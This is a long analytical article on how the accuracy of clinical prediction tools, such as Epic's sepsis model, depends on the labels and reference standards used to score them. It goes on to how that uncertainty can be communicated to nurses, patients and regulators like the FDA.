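These results don't show exactly how much of the 2021 difference came from the label and how much from the setting. Either a change of hospital or a change in which predictions count could account for most or all of it. To separate these effects, researchers would have to apply both labels to the same stays, with the same rule about timing. But the model could score well on the Michigan patients, since it reached 0.87 there when late predictions counted.

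Epic replied, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that other organisations had used the model with different workflows and found that it helped patients. The evidence for this also has a label problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) discuss a before-and-after study in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. That study identified patients by billing codes. If alerts lead staff to record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate among coded patients falls even if no additional patient survives.

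### Three definitions applied to the same patients

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Its training labels use the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Counting only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered this to 0.80 to 0.90, a much smaller fall than the original model's in Michigan. The new version beat the original on every measure at every site, though the comparison somewhat favours it because it was trained to predict the Sepsis-3 label.

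Dutta and colleagues tested the new version on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals, without showing its scores to staff. They applied three definitions of sepsis to the same patients. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Hospitals use SEP-1 to report their quality of care to the US government. The CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event for public health surveillance.

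| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUC, all encounters | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUC, patients admitted through the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

A developer would get the highest AUC by choosing SEP-1 as the label, but the fewest false alarms by choosing Sepsis-3. Staff would have to check about nine flagged patients to find one case under Sepsis-3 and about 17 under the Adult Sepsis Event, a difference large enough that a hospital might reasonably accept only the lower workload.

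The AUC also depends on which patients are included. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, every AUC is at least 0.10 lower, and the range across definitions widens from 0.09 to 0.15.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not fall significantly when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Under Sepsis-3, they dated onset to the order for a culture or antibiotics, so excluding later predictions could hardly change the result. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision also rose, which suggests that sepsis was more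 common in this analysis, so the two AUCs may describe rather different groups.

### What clinicians want to know, and when

Even a perfectly recorded Sepsis-3 onset may come too late to be the target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. A tool that gives 3.4 hours' warning of Sepsis-3 could therefore alert staff more than three hours after they would have wanted to start treatment. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different patients and the survey covered only eight cases.

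Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show that the time frame used in the evaluation can also change the result. They tested a version of Epic's new model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays. They first gave each stay one score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the entire stay for everyone else. The AUC was 0.86. They then checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUC was 0.62, and the share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to about 4%.

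A nurse responding to an alert needs the hourly answer. The drop is not always this large. Dutta and colleagues found that a locally trained version had an AUC of 0.84 for predicting sepsis within eight hours.

Tuttle and colleagues also used a shorter checklist for organ dysfunction than Wong and colleagues, although both groups call their label Sepsis-3. Such details can matter, as Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) report in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*. A report that names only "Sepsis-3" as its label is therefore incomplete.

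### Small errors overall, large errors among the sick

Automated sepsis labels can be right for nearly every patient and still give a poor estimate of sensitivity. According to *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance*, the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%, and 70% of the cases it identifies are real. These figures fit a group of 1,600 patients like this:

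| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label positive | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Label negative | 30 | 1,470 | 1,500 |
| Total | 100 | 1,500 | 1,600 |

The label is wrong for 60 patients, or 3.75%, so a tool's overall accuracy can differ from its agreement with the label by at most 3.75 percentage points. Sensitivity can differ by more. If the tool flags 80 of the 100 patients with a positive label, between 50 and 70 of those 80 have sepsis. The tool may also have flagged anywhere from none to all of the 30 patients whose sepsis the label missed, so its true sensitivity could be anything from 50% to 100%.

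A Swedish algorithm based on Sepsis-3 did better, with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 99%. Better algorithms can close part of the gap, but the standard used to calculate such figures may also miss patients. Wong and colleagues point out that their label includes only patients who eventually had cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected therefore counts as healthy, and a tool that detected it would be marked wrong.

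Alerts can also create positive labels. If a nurse orders a culture and antibiotics because of an alert, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition. Wong and colleagues tested the model while hospitals were using it and acknowledge that this may have inflated its accuracy. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

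One alternative is for experts to confirm cases as they happen, which avoids the problems of billing codes but takes far more work than a database search. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* describes a model built on a hospital-wide cohort in which a specialist unit confirmed every sepsis event as it happened.

### When a tool's inputs determine its label

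A tool can score almost perfectly because its developers calculated the label from the same measurements that they gave the tool. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, demonstrate this with the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems and forms part of Sepsis-3. The liver score depends only on bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver works badly:

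| Bilirubin (mg/dl) | Liver score |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 | 0 |
| Above 1.2, up to 1.9 | 1 |
| Above 1.9, up to 5.9 | 2 |
| Above 5.9, up to 11.9 | 3 |
| Above 11.9 | 4 |

They took about 400,000 sets of measurements from 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim and labelled each with its liver score. A neural network with 43 inputs, including bilirubin, matched the label in 97% of test cases. It had essentially relearned the table. Once the bilirubin level is known, the other 42 inputs can add nothing:

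$$P(\text{score}\mid\text{bilirubin, other inputs}) = P(\text{score}\mid\text{bilirubin}).$$

Hagmann and colleagues then replaced every bilirubin value in the test data with the average, as if nobody had measured it. The network predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the same as always predicting 0.

They conclude that the network had failed to learn other signs of liver trouble. This may be true, but a second network, which they trained without bilirubin, also reached only 76%, so the other inputs may have contained too little information to do better. Either way, the network reached 97% only when it was given the bilirubin level, and a doctor who knows that level can read the score from the table without the tool.

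Their test for this problem has two steps. It uses a readable type of model that adds up a separate curve for each input.

1. Find the smallest set of inputs that reproduces the label almost perfectly.
2. Add the other inputs and check whether their curves become flat, which means that they contribute nothing.

For the liver score, adding bilirubin to four other inputs raised the share of variation the model explained from 26% to 100% and flattened the other four curves. The test also works with a finished tool's predictions in place of the labels, so a hospital could run it without seeing the developer's training data.

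For Sepsis-3, the test singled out one input, suspected infection, which the definition bases on antibiotics and blood cultures. Adding it raised the fit from 6% to 98%. About 98% of observations with a suspected infection also met the organ-dysfunction condition, so the sepsis label in this data set depended almost entirely on what doctors had ordered.

Hagmann and colleagues expect the problem to persist in tools that predict sepsis hours ahead, because a patient's current bilirubin predicts the next reading well. It should be less severe, though, since these tools don't yet have the measurements that will decide the label. The researchers suggest keeping the inputs separate from the labelling process, or forecasting the measurements and then applying the sepsis definition to the forecasts. The ward tool largely avoids the problem because transfers and deaths are not calculated from vital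 signs, although staff do consider vital signs when deciding whom to transfer.

### Text that physicians or other models grade

Generative tools write text, such as consultation notes or advice on treatment, and there is often no recorded event to score that text against. Developers can instead ask physicians to write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. A physician or another AI model then decides which points the answer covers, and the score is the share of points covered.

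The grader's errors affect the score much as label errors do. Suppose a grader gives credit for 90% of the points that an answer satisfies, and wrongly gives credit for 20% of those it doesn't. If the answer really satisfies a share $p$ of the points, its expected score is

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.$$

A tool that satisfies 60% of the points scores 62%, and one that satisfies 80% scores 76%, so the real difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 14. The better tool still ranks first, but only because the grader errs at the same rates on both. A grading model that gave higher scores to text resembling its own could reverse the order.

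Comparing graders with each other can reveal careless or inconsistent marking. Physicians may not agree closely, as with the panel that graded knee X-rays for arthritis. If a rubric omits something important, every grader can apply it perfectly and still miss the same fault.

A better grade may not mean better health. In the Kenyan trial of GPT-4o, physicians rated consultations higher when clinical officers had the tool, but treatment failures did not fall significantly. Nobody could have worked out the size of any benefit to patients from the ratings alone. The physicians rated consultations directly instead of using a rubric, but the same doubt applies to rubric scores.

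### Which labels come close to their targets

The gap between label and target is usually small when the label is a definite event and the user wants to predict that event under existing care. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* notes that the definition of death in hospital, unlike that of sepsis, is typically the same across hospitals. A manager forecasting deaths or intensive-care transfers mainly has to worry about missing and incorrect records.

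Billing codes can differ from the target enough to change both the measured accuracy and which patients are selected. The codes missed at least a third of Sepsis-3 cases in the comparison above, and the health-cost algorithm selected far fewer Black patients than a label based on illness would have. Labels that depend on when clinicians act can be just as misleading, because most of a tool's measured accuracy can come from predictions made after the clinician has already recognised the problem. Automated clinical definitions may be adequate for estimating overall accuracy, but much less so for estimating how many sick patients a tool misses.

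Researchers have largely not measured how far rubric scores depart from patient benefit, though trials can measure this. If a comatose patient died after doctors withdrew life support, no later record can show whether the tool's prediction was right.

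## Telling clinicians and patients about the uncertainty

A nurse who sees a flag from the ward tool cannot tell that the label was a recorded transfer or death, or that this label may be wrong for about 6% of patients. Even if the developers have worked out a sensible margin, someone still has to decide who sees it. Telling people takes up their attention and may put them off a useful tool, so it matters whether the information improves their decisions.

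### Uncertainty about a patient and uncertainty about the label

Most research on showing uncertainty to clinicians concerns the output for a single patient. The ward tool might give one patient a 55% chance of a positive label and another a 95% chance, and a nurse could treat the first flag more cautiously. But the nurse cannot learn from either number what the label records, or how that differs from deterioration under ordinary care.

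Conformal prediction, a popular way of expressing uncertainty about one output, shows the difference clearly. The tool gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the guarantee as a promise that the set contains the true label with a probability the user chooses. If $C(X)$ is the set and the user chooses 90%, then

$$P(L\in C(X)) \ge 0.90.$$

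The guarantee covers the label $L$, not the target $Y$. To derive a guarantee for the target, the developers need to know how often the two differ. If the label and target differ for 5.9% of patients, the developers can promise only that the set contains the target with a probability of at least 90% − 5.9%, or 84.1%.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) make a related distinction between uncertainty about a number itself (direct) and uncertainty about the evidence behind it (indirect). People usually express direct uncertainty as a range and indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats. A note that the ward tool's labels come from patients who received extra care expresses indirect uncertainty. Tal's proposed margin would turn that note into a range, so experiments on both kinds of uncertainty are relevant.

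### Why clinicians might need to know

Tal argues that clinicians think of a tool's accuracy as they would a blood test's. If so, they will take "88% accurate" to describe something the developers never measured. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* gives Tal's view some indirect support through interviews in which AI experts described a "language barrier" with clinicians, and clinicians complained about developers' jargon. Participants suggested using statistical terms that clinicians already know, such as "false positives", but familiar terms can hide the problem. A nurse would take a false positive to be a patient who was never in danger, while the ward tool's false positives include patients whom staff rescued.

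Saying nothing about how a tool was tested may also affect how much people trust it. In the experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, participants were not told whether an AI system had been validated. The researchers think participants probably assumed that it had been and that it made no errors, though they did not test this.

Clinicians can also rely too much on a tool's output. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

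Those radiologists could have seen from the image that the suggestion was wrong. But if the ward tool scores a patient too low because staff usually rescue such patients, a nurse looking at that patient may see nothing that contradicts the score. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that individual clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. This suggests that clinicians need to know which patients a tool is likely to be wrong about, and that a general warning will not help much.

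### Who chooses which errors to tolerate

*Inductive risk* is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a claim, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they need stronger evidence to conclude that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

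The ward tool's developers make this kind of decision when they choose the risk at which the tool flags a patient. Suppose that missing a patient does harm $c_M$ and a false alarm does harm $c_F$. Flagging a patient with risk $p$ does less expected harm than not flagging them if $p\,c_M > (1-p)\,c_F$, or

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M}.$$

If missing a patient is four times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should flag everyone with a risk above 20%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. No data can show which ratio is right, and a nurse who would disagree with the developers' choice cannot tell from the flag what they chose.

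In a well-known reply from 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. On this view, the tool should display a risk of 16% and the ward should choose the threshold. Rudner had anticipated this reply, objecting that somebody still has to accept that 16% is the right probability.

The label–target gap strengthens Rudner's objection. In the earlier example, patients with a very fast pulse had a recorded rate of bad outcomes of 16%, but their risk under ordinary care was 40%. Ward staff who consider a missed patient four times as bad as a false alarm would leave these patients alone if they took 16% as the risk, against their own values. To apply those values correctly, they need to know that the 16% is the recorded rate and not the risk under ordinary care.

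Value judgements can also affect the labels. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas discusses studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. How a pathologist should classify a borderline slide depends partly on whether missing a hazard is worse than overstating one. Developers have to make a similar choice about whether a precautionary transfer to intensive care counts as deterioration, but they can tell the hospital what they chose.

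### Why patients might need to know

Patients have an interest in this information because they bear the consequences of a wrong output. The argument from informed consent is that patients can't properly agree to a treatment without knowing the facts that might change their minds. This argument is fairly weak for the ward tool, where a flag usually leads only to an extra check, but very strong when a family is deciding whether to withdraw life support. In the cardiac-arrest study, ten models with nearly identical AUCs gave widely different estimates of how many patients had almost no chance of recovery. A family told only that the tool was highly accurate wouldn't know that a model with nearly the same AUC might have given a different prognosis.

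Patients may also want to contest a decision. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, describe an invented patient with chest discomfort. The AI gives a 52% chance of acid reflux and a 30% chance of one of three dangerous conditions. The patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest, averaged over the possible diagnoses and weighted by their probabilities, is 5.6%, compared with 0.1% for patients who really have reflux. An insurer that sees only the top diagnosis, reflux, could refuse to pay for a scan even if its own rule was to pay when the risk is at least 2%.

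This patient could challenge the refusal by asking for the full list of probabilities. A patient with asthma whom the pneumonia model had classed as low risk would instead need to know that asthmatics in the data survived because doctors treated them aggressively. Knowing where the labels came from would give this patient a specific reason to think they might be an exception, which they would not get from knowing only that the model is right for most people.

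The gap can also be larger for some groups than for others, as it was for Black patients in Tal's skin cancer example and in the health-cost algorithm. A patient in such a group who hears an overall figure may be worse informed than one who hears nothing. If the ward tool's wrong labels all belong to frail patients, "88%, give or take 7" is badly misleading for a frail patient.

The accuracy figure may strongly influence patients' choices. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) describes a study in which American adults cared more about an AI system's accuracy than about any other attribute.

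### The case for saying less

Clinicians already have too much to read. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, AI experts wanted information about training data and limitations, while radiologists placed more weight on cues they could act on. Participants wanted information that was relevant to the task and didn't clutter the screen. The ward tool flags 240 of every 1,000 patients. A nurse who saw the same caveat with every flag would probably stop reading it, and might start to ignore the flags too.

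Extra information can also persuade people when it shouldn't. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a study in which physicians and lay people judged skin lesions with an AI's help. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendations did more harm than good in some situations.

Disclosing the uncertainty could also reduce patients' trust. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* reports a survey experiment in which people trusted a doctor less, and were less inclined to seek the doctor's help, when the description mentioned that the doctor used AI. Trust was highest when the doctor refused to use it. A hospital can't explain the weaknesses of its labels without revealing that it has a tool, and a patient who stays away as a result may come to more harm than the tool would have caused.

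People also tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones, which psychologists call *ambiguity aversion*. A patient might therefore reject a tool with an accuracy of "81% to 95%" in favour of a nurse working alone, although nobody has measured the nurse's accuracy. A hospital might choose a rival tool advertised as 88% accurate, without a margin of error, and the more honest developer would lose the sale.

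In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John argues more generally that openness can leave people with fewer true beliefs. Lay people usually can't check scientific evidence, so they judge scientists partly by whether they behave as good scientists should. But many people have a mistaken idea of how good science works, and may expect it to involve no disagreement or value judgements. When scientists are completely open, people can mistake normal practice for misconduct and reject claims that are true and well supported. John's example is the climate scientists' emails that hackers released in 2009.

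This could easily happen with labels. A patient who learns that the ward tool's labels are imperfect may conclude that the tool is worthless, without realising that cancer tests have imperfect reference standards too. John gives a good reason to leave out details that would mislead people, but only when the claim being made is well supported. The evidence supports saying that the tool makes useful predictions about who will go to intensive care, but not that it is 88% accurate at finding patients who would deteriorate, because nobody has tested that.

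The risk of overloading clinicians and patients with information mainly affects how much to tell them about the uncertainty and where. Losing trust in the tool is harmful only if people trusted it about as much as they should have, and those who believe an unsupported accuracy figure may trust it too much. Experiments are needed to find out how people react.

### How the public reacts to stated uncertainty

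Some of the best evidence comes from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, prompted by the common assumption that admitting uncertainty reduces trust. They quote one group of researchers who had argued that more openness about uncertainty "does more harm than good".

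In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, here 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw a sentence saying that the estimate was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

| | Estimate only | With a range | With a sentence |
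|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain, but the small drop in trust was not statistically significant. The vague sentence lowered trust more. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and some also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range did not noticeably affect their trust in the number or in the statisticians.

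Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and one group also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12.

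These results weaken the argument from lost trust, but they also raise a problem for Tal's proposal. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and this did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers may therefore react to "88% ± 7" much as they would to "88% ± 2", even though the gap is included to convey that difference.

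Reactions also vary between people. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust, while women with more education generally wanted patients to see it. Showing a margin of error could therefore help the people who are already best informed.

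Nearly all of these experiments measured trust rather than decisions. Van der Bles and colleagues did not study uncertainty about people's own health or test indirect uncertainty, which is closer to a caveat about labels. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* tested indirect uncertainty in trials of Covid advice that described the evidence as high or low in quality or certainty. The first trial had 949 participants. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports that a cue about low-quality evidence made advice on eye protection seem less trustworthy and people less likely to follow it.

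The same article describes new trials in Norway and the United States, in which people were again less willing to wear glasses as protection when told about the uncertainty. The article calls this logical, since people have less reason to act on a doubtful benefit. If a caveat about labels has the same effect, nurses will rely less on the ward tool, which would be an improvement only if they did so for the right patients.

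### How clinicians react to uncertainty about an AI's output

One way to express uncertainty is to hide the outputs that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing trouble. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and six with it. Half of the clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the predictions that the researchers knew to be mostly wrong.

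On the diagnoses that the AI usually got wrong, clinicians were 66% accurate without AI, 56% accurate when they saw its wrong predictions, and 64% accurate when a message replaced those predictions. Hiding the wrong predictions therefore nearly restored accuracy, but clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments with the message than without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Overall accuracy was still similar because they also made fewer false alarms.

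Another approach is to show how confident the AI is. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 pharmacists to check whether pills in a photograph matched the prescribed drug. Each pharmacist checked 100 prescriptions alone and 100 with an AI. Half saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw a chart of its estimated probabilities. The table shows how often they made the right decision:

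| | No AI | Advice only | Advice with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correctly rejects a wrong drug | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI wrongly accepts a wrong drug | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AI correctly accepts the right drug | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI wrongly rejects the right drug | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All prescriptions | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The evidence is weak for Lester and colleagues' conclusion that the probabilities protected pharmacists against advice to accept a wrong drug. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so 83.3% and 76.7% amount to 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

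Overall, pharmacists made slightly fewer errors without the probabilities. Per 100 prescriptions, those who saw them let through about one fewer wrong drug but rejected about two more correct ones. The choice between the two displays therefore involves inductive risk, because the probabilities are an improvement only if letting a wrong drug through is more than about twice as bad as rejecting a correct one. Most people would agree that it is, but wrong drugs made up 24% of the test cases and are much rarer in real pharmacies, where unnecessary rejections would be a bigger problem.

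Smaller studies give mixed results. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts classified blood cells with an AI that displayed an uncertainty score, and still agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), an experiment with 28 health professionals found that high confidence scores made them trust the AI too much and lowered their diagnostic accuracy, while low scores made them slower and more cautious.

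Showing uncertainty can increase trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on spine scans. When they also saw where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rating rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and they worked faster. The added trust is good if the AI's confidence is reliable. However, the ward tool will confidently give low scores to patients whom staff nearly always rescue, and a nurse who has learned to trust confident scores will be more likely to leave those patients alone.

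### How patients react

*Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care* (Gökmen and Demir Gökmen, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 120 patients awaiting surgery in Türkiye. A nurse talked with half of them about AI for five to seven minutes, explaining that AI may support staff but doesn't replace them, that the care team remains responsible, and that information from AI may be general or uncertain. The other half had an equally long talk about routine preparation.

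Anxiety before surgery was 9.3 points after the talk about AI and 12.5 after the other talk. It fell by at least two points in 48 of the 60 patients who had the AI talk, but in only one of the other 60. This is a surprisingly large difference for a few minutes' conversation. The patients and nurses knew which talk they were having, and the patients rated their own anxiety soon afterwards, so some may have given the answers they thought the nurses wanted.

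These patients' care involved no AI tool, and the talk mentioned uncertainty but also reassured them about human control. The trial therefore shows that a nurse can mention AI's uncertainty without alarming patients, at least when the message is general. It didn't test how patients would react to hearing that a particular tool may be wrong about people like them.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling clinicians or patients what a tool's labels mean improves their decisions. The studies above varied a range around a statistic, the quality of some evidence, or the AI's confidence in one output. In the clinician studies, the researchers scored people's decisions against the studies' own labels. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, physicians made these labels by reviewing the patients' records, so a clinician who spotted something the reviewers had missed would have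 been marked wrong.

### A statement for nurses

The ward tool's developers could give nurses this statement:

> A flag means that the patient resembles earlier patients who went to intensive care or died within seven days. In a test on 1,000 patients, this happened to 160 of the 240 flagged patients and 40 of the 760 unflagged patients. Staff gave some of those patients extra treatment, so the tool may give a very sick patient a low score if staff usually rescued similar patients. It may also score frail patients too low, because the hospital does not learn of every death after discharge. We estimate that the tool correctly predicts whether a patient would get worse under ordinary ward care for 88% of patients (range 81% to 95%). Most of this range comes from our judgement about the records, not from measurement. Staff should check flagged patients sooner, but should not reduce checks or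 treatment because a patient has no flag.

"Went to intensive care or died" describes the label, whereas "deteriorated" would suggest that the developers had measured the target. The statement gives separate counts for flagged and unflagged patients because a nurse always knows which group a patient is in. Positive percent agreement, which is 80% here, instead measures the share of patients with a bad outcome whom the tool had flagged. The counts depend on how sick the ward's patients are, so a hospital should replace them with its own when it can.

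The second paragraph names the kinds of patients whom the tool may score too low and explains why, so a nurse who knows that a patient has been getting extra treatment can give a low score less weight. A vague sentence about uncertainty would give the nurse nothing to act on, and in the experiments such sentences lowered trust.

The estimate comes with a range because van der Bles and colleagues recommend giving one. In their experiments, adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see a number as less certain. The statement also says that most of the range is a judgement, so that readers don't mistake it for a measurement. Developers who can't defend the error rates behind the range should leave this paragraph out.

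The final paragraph gives an instruction based on the uncertainty, since readers may not notice how wide a range is. It includes a warning specifically about unflagged patients because, in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the clinicians who saw no prediction missed more diagnoses. The screen could show only this paragraph to avoid clutter, with the rest one click away and in staff training.

### A statement for patients

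A patient could receive a shorter version:

> A computer program helps nurses on this ward decide whom to check more often. It compares your measurements, such as your pulse, with those of earlier patients. The program can be wrong. In a test, it missed 40 of the 200 patients who later went to intensive care or died. It may miss people who are frail, or who have the kind of illness that usually gets extra treatment. Your nurses and doctors decide on your care, and they will keep checking on you even if the program does not flag you. If you feel worse, tell a nurse straight away. You can ask what the program showed about you, and if you think it is wrong, a doctor will look at your case again.

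This version gives the number of missed patients because a miss is the error most likely to hurt the reader. "Became seriously ill" would be gentler than "went to intensive care or died", but it would present the label as if it were the target. Some patients may find the plain wording frightening, so the hospital should test it with former patients first. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen did this with their materials and removed technical and promotional language in response to the advisers' comments.

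The statement leaves out the 88% and its range because a patient can learn little about their own case from an average over all patients, and cannot do much with it. It mentions frailty and extra treatment because patients often know whether these apply to them. It includes a sentence about who decides because patients may not know whether AI replaces their clinicians, a concern that Gökmen and Demir Gökmen also addressed. The warning comes first because reassurance alone could make patients trust the program too much.

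The last sentence gives patients a way to contest the result. The hospital has to honor both its promise that "a doctor will look at your case again" and its promise to keep checking unflagged patients. If it plans to use the tool to save nurses' time by checking those patients less often, the statement would be false, and patients would have a much stronger claim to know about the gap.

Humpherys and Jones recommend testing whether users understand an output and make good decisions with it, not just whether they like how it looks. To test the nurses' statement, researchers could randomly assign nurses to read either the statement or only the words "88% accurate", then show both groups the same invented patients. Some of these patients would have low scores only because staff usually rescue people like them. The statement works if the nurses who read it rely on the score less than the other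 group does for those patients, and about as much for the rest. If they rely on it less for every patient, the statement has lowered their trust without helping them see where the tool goes wrong.

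## What regulators require and what developers disclose

A regulator decides whether hospitals can buy a tool, and it can demand information that the developer would not otherwise publish. It often decides by comparing the tool's accuracy with a threshold or with an existing device. These comparisons mean little if developers scored their tools against different reference standards.

Suppose a regulator wants a sensitivity of at least 75% from tools that predict who would deteriorate under ordinary ward care. Three developers each test a tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would deteriorate. All three tools have a specificity of 90%.

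| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Labels | Hospital records | Panel that makes no mistakes | Hospital records |
| Does the tool repeat the labels' errors? | Only by chance | There are none | Always |
| Reported sensitivity | 157/220 (71%) | 160/200 (80%) | 180/220 (82%) |

The hospital records have the error rates assumed earlier for the ward tool. They miss 20 of the 200 patients who would deteriorate and wrongly mark 40 of the other 800 as positive. The regulator would reject the best tool and approve the other two, and the worst tool would have the highest score.

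If the regulator knew the records' error rates, it could correct for label errors and raise Tool A's 71% to the true 85%. But the same method would raise Tool C's 82% to 99%, because the correction assumes that the tool's errors are unrelated to the label's. The regulator therefore also needs to know how the developers made the labels and whether they trained the tool on labels with the same faults.

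Comparisons between devices are especially important in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices. Most reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Performance testing is part of that comparison.

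### The FDA's 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guidance with nonbinding recommendations on what makers should include when they apply to sell an AI device. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the lower-priority of two lists of planned guidance. That fiscal year ended in September 2026, so a final version may have replaced the draft.

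The draft describes a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about each patient's condition, and recommends that it reflect the clinical task. How much a maker should disclose about the standard depends on the document:

| Document | Main readers | What it should include about the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Application | FDA reviewers | How the maker established it, its inherent uncertainty, and how the maker handled unclear or missing results |
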